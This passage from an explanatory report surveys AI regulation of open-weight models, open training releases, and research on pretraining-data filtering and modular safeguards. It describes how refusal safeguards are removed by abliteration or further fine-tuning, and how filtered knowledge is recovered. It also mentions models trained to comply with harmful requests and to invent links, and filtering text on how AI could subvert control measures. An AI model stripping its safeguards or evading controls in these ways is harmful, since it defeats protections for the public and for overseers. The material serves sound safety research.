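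Under SB 53, publishing weights counts as deployment because the definition includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. An open-weight company must therefore do the same paperwork as a closed one. Incident reports will probably reveal less about open models, since a developer that cannot see how people use its model may learn of an incident only from the news, if at all.

The law takes a clear position on one dispute about marginal risk by letting developers disregard the danger from information that is already public in a similar form, such as in a textbook. This exemption doesn't apply if the only other source is a general-purpose AI model, such as a rival's chatbot, which makes it harder for companies to justify risky releases by pointing to one another's.

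SB 53 probably does not cover people who modify someone else's model. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass its threshold. A university that fine-tunes a downloaded model for a few hours has not used that much, and neither has someone who spends a few hours removing the model's safeguards.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It too is aimed at the companies that train the largest models, and it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident.

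### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act applies to many more models. For the European Commission to treat a model as general-purpose under its July 2025 guidelines, the model must have been trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of California's threshold, and be able to generate language or turn text into images or video, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

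The Act calls the organisation responsible for a model its provider. When several groups build one together, the provider is usually whoever coordinates the project, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. For a project like BigScience, the provider could be Hugging Face.

Since August 2025 the provider of a new general-purpose model has had four main duties:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
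- give information to businesses that build on the model;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this requirement and from the first two duties. Open Future's *European Commission clarifies conditions for benefiting from exceptions for open-source GPAI models* identifies the relevant articles as 53(2) and 54(6). These providers still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data.

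To qualify, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use. The licence must let people use, modify and share the model without commercial restrictions, and the developer may not make money from access to it. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that charging businesses for a separate licence counts as making money, and so does collecting users' personal data, unless strictly for security. Llama 2's licence would probably not have qualified, because it excluded the largest companies. BLOOM's is harder to judge, since it restricts harmful uses rather than commercial ones.

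The exemption does not require a developer to release its training data or training code, so an open-weight company can qualify on the same terms as a fully open lab, although the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI has stricter requirements.

The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which the Commission presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The exemption exists because anyone who can download a model can learn much of what its provider would otherwise have to document. But publishing a model does not make it less able to help someone attack a power grid, and the provider cannot withdraw it later. The Act's preamble therefore does not treat transparency as enough reason to exempt such a model. Its provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. An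 open provider has to do most of this before it publishes the weights.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to withdraw a model. For an open model, such an order would affect only people who had not yet downloaded it.

### Who answers for a modified model

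Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the change uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Many companies keep their training compute private. When it is unknown, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

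The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that even above the limit, the new provider normally has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But anyone who modifies a model with systemic risk heavily enough takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

This helps researchers, since EleutherAI could make thousands of quirky models by fine-tuning without becoming the provider of any of them. But the rule measures the training compute a change uses, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is. Abliteration can remove a model's refusals with almost no training, so a person who publishes an abliterated model stays far below the limit. The Commission might still act in an extreme case, because it calls the limit indicative and its underlying test is whether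 the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

SB 1047 and the EU guidelines both set the threshold for modifying a model at roughly a third of a baseline amount of training compute, but they treat changes below it differently. California would have held the original developer responsible for the modified copy. The EU usually doesn't give the person who made the change a provider's duties, and the original developer could not have prevented the change. Neither approach deals well with a change that takes little compute but makes a model dangerous.

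### Two open models against the thresholds

A developer can estimate training compute with a short formula:

compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For each token, the model uses about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight.

For the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens, this gives:

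6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.2 × 10²² FLOP

Ai2's Olmo 3 32B, released in November 2025, has 32 billion weights and saw about 5.5 trillion tokens in pretraining:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The second figure leaves out later stages of training, but doubling it would not change any of the results below.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Pythia-12B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
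| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | Below, so no duties | Above, so a copyright policy and a summary of training data |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Far below | About a tenth of the threshold |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Far below | About a hundredth of the threshold |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ and $100 million | Far below | About a hundredth of the compute threshold |

Ai2's duties for Olmo 3 depend on whether it meets the conditions of the open-source exemption, as the model's permissive licence and published components suggest it does. They also depend on whether a non-profit's free release counts as supplying a model "in the course of a commercial activity", as the Act requires. If it does not, Ai2 has even fewer duties. In either case, a lab that publishes its training data should find that data easy to summarise.

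If a hospital fine-tuned Olmo 3 32B on one billion tokens of medical text, it would use about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The EU threshold for becoming a provider would be a third of the compute used to train the original model, or about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is more than 1,800 times what the hospital would use.

Large companies' open models can be in a very different position. In 2024, Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but well under half of California's. In Europe, Meta would have to do extra safety work on a new model of that size even under a fully open-source licence, but California's SB 53 would not apply to the model.

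Developers keep getting more ability out of the same compute, which weakens all these thresholds. NTIA made a similar point about thresholds based on parameter count, since new small models can match older large ones. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions each year, with advice from the open-source community and others, but only legislators can change the definitions. Legislators acknowledge in the law's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

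### What the open labs asked for

EleutherAI and Hugging Face were among several groups that wrote to EU lawmakers in 2023, asking for lighter duties on open models and protection for people who collaborate on them. The final AI Act gave them much of this. In California, they didn't want developers of open models to have to make promises about other people's modifications, and SB 53 does not require such promises. Their efforts were not the only influence, because much larger companies also opposed SB 1047, an earlier bill.

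They have had less success in getting computing power. In her statement to the US Senate, Biderman asked for more money for the Department of Energy's AI research and for the National AI Research Resource, a programme to give academics access to computing. She said that of the world's five largest public language models, only the smallest had come from the United States, and that no American university had trained one with 20 billion weights. The research resource began as a pilot in January 2024. In March 2025 Ai2 and Hugging Face each urged the White House to support open research, and the Action Plan that followed endorsed both the resource and open models.

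EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Mozilla had also praised SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. SB 53 keeps the idea but creates only a group to design the cluster. Both the group and its report, due by January 2027, depend on funding from the legislature.

Biderman asked most emphatically for clear rules on copyright and AI training. She told senators that every month she spoke with another organisation that wanted to be more open but feared the legal consequences. Most disputes over training data have instead gone to the courts.

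## 2024 onward: releasing training data and methods as well as weights

Most of the debate over open models concerns weights, but a fully open lab also publishes its data, code and methods, which carry different risks. Someone who downloads weights gets one model with the abilities and safeguards its developer gave it, whereas a published method explains how to build new models, perhaps larger ones. Anyone who repeats the training can leave out the part that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. They need enough computing power to do the training, so a method is of little use to a criminal with a laptop and much more useful to a company or government with a data centre.

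### What a full release contains

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training stages. Ai2 pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. It then trained them on 100 billion tokens richer in maths, programming and worked reasoning, a stage called midtraining, and after that on long documents. Finally, it fine-tuned them, which it calls post-training, using example answers, preference data and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and gets a reward for success.

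Ai2 published the data, code and checkpoints for all of these stages, along with training logs and its evaluation software. It also released the nine trillion tokens of cleaned text from which it chose the pretraining mix, so other researchers can choose a different mix.

Training the 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. This excludes most of the research, because Ai2 had worked out the recipe on smaller models. Outsiders can skip much of that work by starting from the published recipe, which is why researchers want such releases and some people worry about them.

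MBZUAI announced K2 Horizon in September 2026 as a family of six models that were fully open at every size, but the largest is only open-weight until its data, training code and intermediate checkpoints are released. In early September, MBZUAI wrote on that model's page, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, that these "will be released".

Ai2 released Olmicro on 30 November 2026 to replace Pythia as a set of small models for studying training. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports that the smallest model takes about a day to pretrain on one machine with eight GPUs, so a university group could repeat the run several times.

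| | Olmo 3 | K2 Horizon (early September 2026) | Olmicro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 7 billion and 32 billion | Six sizes, 0.9 billion to 375 billion | Five sizes, 275 million to 2.7 billion |
| Final weights | Yes | Yes for the largest; the 32-billion model came out unfinished | Yes |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Yes, from every stage | Yes for the 7-billion model; promised for the 32-billion and 375-billion ones | 1,707 |
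| Training data and code | Yes | Promised for the 32-billion and 375-billion models | Yes |

Olmicro differs from Pythia in two ways that matter for research. The larger Olmicro models were trained on more text than the smaller ones, so a difference between a larger and a smaller model could come from the extra text. Four-fifths of Olmicro's layers also keep a running summary of the text instead of attending to each earlier token, so some findings about its internals may not apply to models with a more conventional design.

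### How the models compare

In Ai2's own tests, an updated version of the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model did about as well as Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 32B, which had trained on roughly six times as many tokens. Olmo scored higher than Qwen on a 2025 mathematics competition (78.1 to 70.9) but lower on graduate-level science questions (57.5 to 67.3).

A developer can tune a model to the tests it watches during training, so four other tests in the paper, which Ai2 ran on Olmo 3 only after releasing it, are more informative. On all four, the 32-billion-weight base model trailed the older Qwen 2.5 32B, by between 3.5 and 18.5 points, and beat Stanford's fully open Marin 32B. At this size, full openness, or the smaller budgets that usually go with it, still meant weaker performance. Wolfe, in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, also places Olmo 3 behind the top frontier models and thinks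 its value lies in its transparency.

Ai2 reports that its largest Olmicro model averages 56.5 on its test suite, nearly matching the 56.7 of Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B after training on less than half as many tokens. MBZUAI claims that its largest K2 Horizon model matches or beats open-weight models up to 2.6 times its size at using tools and carrying out long tasks.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

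Ai2's OLMoTrace highlights phrases in a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. It searches trillions of tokens quickly by using an index of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by what follows. A phrase can then be looked up like a word in a dictionary. Each comparison halves the part of the index left to search, so searching five trillion entries takes only about log₂(5 × 10¹²) ≈ 42 steps.

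*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searched OLMo 2's training data for word-for-word matches with the model's answers to moral questions in several languages, and found little overlap. Most of the overlap was in the reasoning around a judgement, not in the judgement itself. This is evidence against simple copying, but a model can also learn a moral view from thousands of differently worded passages, which an exact search would miss.

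In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) estimated whether learning from a given training document would adjust a model's weights in a direction that helps with a given question. This method does not need matching words. They scored 5.68 million of Olmo 3 7B's training documents, sorted into 576 categories by topic and format, and averaged the scores in each category.

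Different kinds of text mattered for questions about social situations than for the other three sets of questions, which covered science reasoning, science knowledge and social-science knowledge. Stories, advice and customer-support conversations were especially important for the social questions. The text-category scores for social reasoning correlated at most 0.22 with those for any other set, while the scores for the other three sets correlated with one another at 0.76 or more.

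To test whether this text mattered, the researchers trained the model to forget it. Accuracy on social questions fell by 1.6 percentage points more than when the model forgot random documents on the same topics. This small but clear effect was weak or absent for two of the other sets and reversed for science reasoning, so the causal test supports the method for only one ability in one model. The study also used about 37,000 GPU-hours, more than many university groups could afford even with free data.

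### Finding leaked test questions

When a lab releases a model's weights but not its training data, outsiders have to infer from the model's behaviour whether that data included a test's questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) investigated why Qwen2.5 improved on a well-known maths test even when reinforcement learning rewarded it at random. On newly written arithmetic problems, which could not have been in the training data, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. This is good evidence that the old test had leaked into the training data, but nobody outside Alibaba could check the data to confirm it.

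Ai2 was able to search Olmo 3's midtraining data for text from the tests it planned to use on the model. Ettinger and colleagues found whole sets of questions and answers inside datasets that other groups had published. They then trained the model twice on 100 billion tokens, with and without the leaked material. Removing the material substantially lowered scores on some reading comprehension and maths tests, but slightly raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, probably because the leaked copy was in a different format from the test.

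So finding a leak does not show that it inflated the score. Checking that requires a second training run. Even then, some of the lower scores may be due to Ai2 also removing legitimate practice questions, which test makers publish for training. Ai2 focused its removals on the later stages of base training, where models seem to memorise most, so leaked questions may remain in the pretraining text.

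Open training data also lets researchers check whether a model has already seen their test questions. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) studied whether models can track other people's false beliefs. It used OLMo 2 for its detailed case study because the researchers could confirm that the model's training data did not contain their questions.

### Retraining with one thing changed

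Preference training made OLMo 2 more willing to answer some harmful requests, which Ai2 had not intended. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced the change to particular examples. The researchers ran each example's accepted and rejected answers through the model as it was before preference training, averaged its internal numbers over each answer, and subtracted the rejected average from the accepted one. The result, v, approximates the direction in which the example pushes the model. They calculated a similar direction, b, for the unwanted behaviour and scored every example by how closely the two lined up:

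score = (b · v) / (‖b‖ ‖v‖)

An example with a score near 1 pushes the model towards the behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri ranked all 378,341 examples, changed 30,000 of them and repeated the preference training. Removing the highest-ranked examples cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%, and swapping their accepted and rejected labels cut it by 78%. Ai2 had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade candidate answers, and in some of the faulty examples GPT-4o had given the top grade to an answer that complied with a harmful request.

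The ranking cost about $30 in computing. Xiao and Aranguri used OLMo 2 because the experiment required the preference data, the training code and a checkpoint from before the model was trained on that data.

Removing suspect examples does not always work so well. An Alignment Forum post, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, reports disappointing results from similar experiments on an earlier stage of Olmo's post-training. Xiao and Aranguri studied one behaviour in depth, so their result shows that filtering can work, but does not show that it works reliably.

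Researchers at Goodfire, the interpretability company where Aranguri works, have since used Olmo 3's preference data to predict what a model will learn before the full training run. They found that preference training taught the model to offer many more links on sensitive subjects, and that almost all of the links were invented. A developer that saw only the finished model might have mistaken the extra links for an improvement.

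### From Books3 to the Common Pile

Labs that publish their data also show copyright holders what they used. About an eighth of EleutherAI's Pile was Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that the developer Shawn Presser had taken from a pirate library. He wanted independent researchers to have something like the undisclosed book collections used to train GPT-3.

Meta named Books3 in its paper on the first LLaMA, and in July 2023 the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued the company. The next month a Danish anti-piracy group got the site hosting Books3 to take it down, and The Atlantic began publishing the names of authors whose books were in the dataset. In October the politician Mike Huckabee and other writers sued Meta, Microsoft, Bloomberg and EleutherAI, though they later dropped EleutherAI from the case.

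American judges have given developers a partial victory. In June 2025 one judge ruled for Meta in the case Silverman had joined, but said that the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments and that others might win. The same week, another judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books but not keep a permanent library of pirated ones. Anthropic had downloaded Books3 and other collections, and it later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

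These cases give developers a reason to keep even lawful data private, because authors find it harder to sue when they cannot show that their book was used. Anthropic's case shows that secrecy is not complete protection, since a court can order a company to disclose its records. Copyright researchers can also search open data. Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026) reports that a group at Stony Brook University is using Ai2's search tool to work out whether a model's snippets of a book came from a pirated copy or a leaked manuscript.

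EleutherAI and its partners tried to avoid this problem by releasing the Common Pile in June 2025. It contains eight terabytes of text, roughly nine times as much as the Pile, from 30 sources that include government documents, old books, research papers, computer code and video transcripts. Every work had to be in the public domain or carry a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose, which ruled out licences that forbid commercial use or modified versions. The team also left out sources where people seemed to have put open licences on work they did not own, though nobody can check every document in a collection this large.

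To test the data, the team trained two versions of Comma, a model with seven billion weights, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. In the team's own tests, both performed about as well as the 7-billion-weight models from Meta's first two Llama generations, which had used similar amounts of computing. Comma was relatively strong on code and factual knowledge and weaker on everyday common sense, perhaps because openly licensed text includes few casual web pages. It was far behind newer models such as Qwen 3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

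The Common Pile shows that developers can train a useful model without unlicensed text, but not that there is enough openly licensed text for the best models. The longer Comma training run already had to repeat the same material.

### The case against publishing methods

The objection that EleutherAI's models would speed up AI for everyone also applies to published methods, which careless developers can use even if the original model's weights stay private.

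Conjecture, the alignment company that two of EleutherAI's founders started, wrote rules in response to this argument. Its July 2022 policy classified information as secret (known only to named individuals), private (shared only within a chosen group) or public. The policy was mainly meant to limit the spread of ideas that could make AI more capable. It also covered alignment research, because a researcher who learns how a model works may also learn how to build a better one.

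In April 2023 Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar argument about interpretability. He supported the research but urged people to keep it closed if it produced insights that could significantly advance AI. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan replied that month that no single rule would fit every finding. They proposed publishing work with little potential to improve capabilities, and sharing riskier work first with a few trusted people.

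Some evidence already supported the concern. Anthropic's researchers had described components called induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern it saw earlier in the text. Academics designing an alternative to the standard model architecture then used an induction-head task to find what their design lacked. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) suggests that Matlin and Chakraborty's tracing study could also help developers decide what data to train on. A developer could use that to make a model safer or simply more capable.

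Fully open labs also have a reason to publish new capability methods, not just old ones. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, by one of the model's creators, argues that fully open models need to be competitive to survive, and cannot just copy models from six to twelve months earlier. Ettinger and colleagues published changes that made their reinforcement learning four times faster. In 2022 EleutherAI could defend its releases by saying that it was repeating what larger companies had already done, but Ai2 can no longer use that defence for everything it releases.

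People who favour publication reply that secrecy would slow safety research more than it slows the leading labs, which have their own methods and far more computing power. Alignment is a small field, and researchers who cannot read one another's work repeat experiments and miss mistakes. Conjecture itself published an early report on sparse autoencoders in December 2022, and other groups, including EleutherAI, later developed the method. Because the method was public, outsiders could later show that the features it finds may depend on chance.

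This reply is convincing for most interpretability research, which has so far done more to explain existing models than to improve new ones. It is weaker for training recipes, whose main purpose is to make models more capable. Hobbhahn and Chan's approach also has a practical weakness, because researchers have to guess how others might use a finding, and publishing it helps their careers.

### Tülu 3 as a test case

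Ai2's Tülu 3, released in November 2024, is a good test of the argument because it is almost entirely a method. Ai2 started from Meta's Llama 3.1 weights instead of pretraining a new model, and published the data, code and instructions for turning those weights into an assistant. Companies had released many such assistants while saying little about how they made them.

After the usual example conversations and preference data, the recipe adds a last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks whose answers a program can check:

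reward = v − β × drift

Here v is a fixed positive number if the answer is right and zero if it is wrong. Drift measures how far the model has moved from its starting behaviour, and β sets the penalty for moving. If the question is 24 × 18, v is positive only if the model answers 432, so nobody has to judge whether the answer sounds good.

Ai2 used its own recipe the most. The Letter Two's *Ai2 Unveils the Tiniest OLMo 2 Model* (2025) describes how Ai2 used the three stages for OLMo 2, and Olmo 3's midtraining data includes about 1.1 billion tokens of Tülu 3's example conversations. Stanford's Marin project also trained its assistant partly on those conversations. The known users are mostly open labs, but a company that used the recipe privately would have no reason to announce it.

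People who think publication changes little can point to DeepSeek. It previewed a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason in the same week that Ai2 released Tülu 3, and two months later it published the details of a reward similar to Tülu 3's. On this view, the central idea would have spread without Ai2. A critic can answer that Ai2 published a working recipe, which saved less experienced developers months of trial and error. Roughly 110,000 of the recipe's 940,000 example conversations dealt with safety, including when to refuse, and anyone who copies the recipe can delete them.

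The faulty preference examples that Xiao and Aranguri found in OLMo 2 came from Ai2's use of this recipe. Any lab that had copied the grading process could have copied the fault too, but publishing the examples also allowed two outsiders to find it. Careful developers can use the correction to check their own data for the same problem, but a developer that does not care whether its model refuses harmful requests can use the recipe and ignore the correction.

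## 2025 onward: safeguards built in during pretraining

Fine-tuning a model to refuse requests leaves its knowledge in the weights, so anyone who has them can get the answers back with a little more training.

Researchers have tried to make such safeguards last. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) found that developers of new methods often report resistance to thousands of training examples. When other researchers tested the methods, the best survived only several hundred training steps. The more durable methods also tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

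A developer could instead keep dangerous material out of pretraining, where models acquire most of their knowledge. A model that never learned how to do something cannot explain it, even if it doesn't refuse the request. Open labs are well placed to test this idea because they control pretraining and can publish exactly what they changed. Several large companies had said they filtered their data for safety, but none had given precise details of what they removed or what effect it had.

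### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment in full. EleutherAI did the work with the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The researchers could publish most of their data and results because they filtered out "proxy" knowledge, biology that relates to weapons but is harmless in itself.

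The filter had two stages. For the first, the team used Meta's Llama 3.3 to extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers that experts had labelled as covering the proxy subjects. They dropped terms that were also common in ordinary biology, which left 6,178. A simple program searched more than 400 million documents for these terms and approved any document that contained fewer than two of them, which included about 92% of the web pages. In the second stage, a small language model trained on 198,000 labelled documents classified the rest as documents to keep or remove.

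The keyword search runs on ordinary processors and costs almost nothing. Preparing and running the whole filter took 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 3.14 × 10²² for training one model:

(2.62 × 10²⁰) / (3.14 × 10²²) ≈ 0.83%

The keyword list flagged 98% of the labelled test documents it should have, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and the same design as the Pythia model of that size. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining text, which included more science. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For another, the "strong filter" removed every document the keyword list flagged, which was 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. The "weak filter" removed the same web documents, but in midtraining it used the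 second filtering stage to keep flagged documents that were harmless, so it removed only 5.0% of the midtraining documents. Each run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and the contract for all the pretraining cost $476,000.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues measured biological knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public test with four possible answers to each question. The test is flawed, because someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% right. Three other language models correctly answered 405 of the questions, nearly a third, when they saw only the answers. The team removed those questions. They also made a second version in which the model never sees the four answers together, and they checked which one it assigns the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

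| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Proxy biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On multiple-choice questions, the weak filter removed about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. When the answers were scored separately, the weak filter removed most of the lead and the strong filter removed all of it. Neither filter harmed general ability much. The model trained with the weak filter had a higher average, but almost entirely because of one reading test, so this is little evidence that filtering improves a model.

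The unfiltered model didn't know much biology either. The team stopped training it when it got about half of the original test right, and spent the rest of their budget on filtering experiments. The results show that a filter can keep a weak model from learning a subject it would otherwise have half learned, but doing the same for a model that would otherwise have mastered the subject is harder.

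### Resistance to further training

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the finished models further on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subjects. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models had improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. They also tested circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal numbers when it processes a forbidden subject. A model protected only by circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of the same training.

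Training on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons also made circuit breaking fail, but it did not change the filtered models' scores. An honest user, such as a hospital fine-tuning a model on its own records, could therefore remove a safeguard like circuit breaking without knowing it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the paper, EleutherAI says it is claiming resistance, not robustness. It doesn't expect a filter to withstand unlimited training on good data, but hopes that resistance is enough against people who have little data. The paper also acknowledges this limit. Ten thousand steps is more than ten times what earlier safeguards withstood, but it isn't a lot of training. The test took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour.

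The protection therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to get suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the project behind WMDP spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and they think genuinely dangerous material would be harder to assemble. But the $200,000 also paid for test questions and work on other subjects, so the biology text alone presumably cost less. O'Brien and colleagues say nobody yet understands how much effort it takes to build a dangerous dataset or how well a model would learn from it.

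The 10,000-step figure also comes from the team that built the safeguard, and earlier methods looked much stronger before outsiders tested them. The team did divide the work somewhat, with EleutherAI's Kyle O'Brien leading the filtering and Stephen Casper, then at the AI Security Institute, leading the attacks. It also published the models and asked others to try to break them.

### What a filter cannot do

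A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered models did little better than guessing. With the right abstract in the prompt, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, and filtering with circuit breaking was the best defence overall. But every defence failed when the team both trained the models further and supplied text in the prompt.

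How serious this is depends on what the model adds to the text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model. That seems right for a single fact in an abstract, but an expert gets more from a search than a novice does. Casper and colleagues note that nobody seems to have tested whether a large model that knows biology also searches better than one that doesn't. If it does, a model's lack of biology knowledge still offers some protection after a user connects it to the web.

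The team also tried teaching the models false biology by having Claude rewrite the dangerous papers with errors and mixing the results into midtraining. This didn't help, and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The team suspects that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

Filtering seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that, after ordinary safety training, the models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that explaining a laboratory technique requires precise facts that appear in few documents, whereas a model can be rude or agree to a harmful request without specific knowledge. Examples of bad behaviour may also help it learn what to avoid.

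Filtering pretraining data is harder for cyberattacks than for biology. A programmer who fixes a security flaw has to understand how someone could exploit it, and much of that understanding comes from ordinary programming. A filter strict enough to make a model useless to hackers might also make it bad at programming, which few developers would accept. Casper and colleagues list this overlap among the open questions about filtering.

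### Does filtering work on larger models?

A larger model might need a stricter filter because it can learn from fewer examples or work out a missing fact from harmless text. But it also gains more from specialist text, so it may lose more when that text is missing.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far. The researchers, mostly from the company AE Studio with two from Anthropic, trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, each on an amount of text suited to its size. As size increased, the filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the excluded subjects but stayed close on everything else. The researchers suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones gain more from the specialist material.

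The larger filtered models also recovered less of the missing ability after further training. But the researchers used about half a million tokens for this further training at every model size, so it became smaller relative to the original training as the models grew. An attacker with a larger model might well use more text. The largest model they tested was also smaller than EleutherAI's, and hundreds of times smaller than the largest open-weight models of 2026.

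Results from companies are mixed. Roland and colleagues cite work at Anthropic that found filtering highly effective at removing harmful information about weapons. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, was ineffective. Companies rarely say how much text they removed or how they chose it, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI used a poor filter or filtering works less well on stronger models. Casper and colleagues think filtering works when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but fails for narrow scientific topics and simple tendencies such as toxicity.

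Researchers have also begun to filter other subjects. O'Brien has since worked with people at Geodesic Research, a British non-profit, and Redwood Research to remove text about how an AI system could subvert the measures meant to control it. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of subversion but preserved their general knowledge of machine learning.

### Modules that a developer can switch off

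Filtering withholds knowledge from every user, including vaccine designers. A developer could train one model for the public and another for vetted virologists, but each extra version would need its own pretraining run. Roland and colleagues designed a method called GRAM to produce several versions from one run.

A language model's layers contain blocks that do much of the work of storing knowledge. GRAM adds a few small blocks, or modules, beside each of the main ones, with one module for each restricted subject. The layer adds up the results:

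output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

Here x is the list of numbers entering the layer, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module both run. Training always adjusts the module, but in the main experiment it adjusted the rest of the model only half the time, so most of the virology knowledge ended up in the module. On general text, training adjusts the core, sometimes with a random module switched on so that the core learns to work with or without one. The developer can later switch off or delete the virology module.

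The main experiment used models with 800 million weights, 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Roland and colleagues measured knowledge by asking how far through its training an ordinary model had reached the same prediction error:

compute ratio = ordinary model's training needed to reach that error / ordinary model's full training

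A ratio of 1 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as the fully trained ordinary model, and a ratio of 0.6 means it predicts that text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training.

GRAM nearly matched separately trained filtered models, both on the subjects it kept and on those it removed, and took a fifth as much compute to train as five such models. It also resisted retraining much better than a method meant to erase knowledge from a finished model. A simpler approach, which trains a small add-on for each subject after pretraining, worked about as well in most tests, but GRAM did better when the researchers switched on several subjects at once and when labels were missing. With only half of the training text labelled, the ratio on the subjects meant to be removed was 0.85 for ordinary filtering and 0.60 for GRAM, probably because a module that already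 specialises in virology absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers.

A ratio of 0.60 still represents a good deal of knowledge. The test also measures how well a model predicts text, which is only loosely related to what someone could do with the model. This matters especially for cybersecurity, because the restricted data was research papers, while ordinary computer code stayed in the core. A model that predicts those papers badly might still write working attacks.

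An open lab could delete the dangerous modules and publish the rest. Roland and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test what happens when a developer trains such a model to be an assistant. That training could blur the separation between the dangerous modules and the rest of the model.

### Teaching good behaviour early

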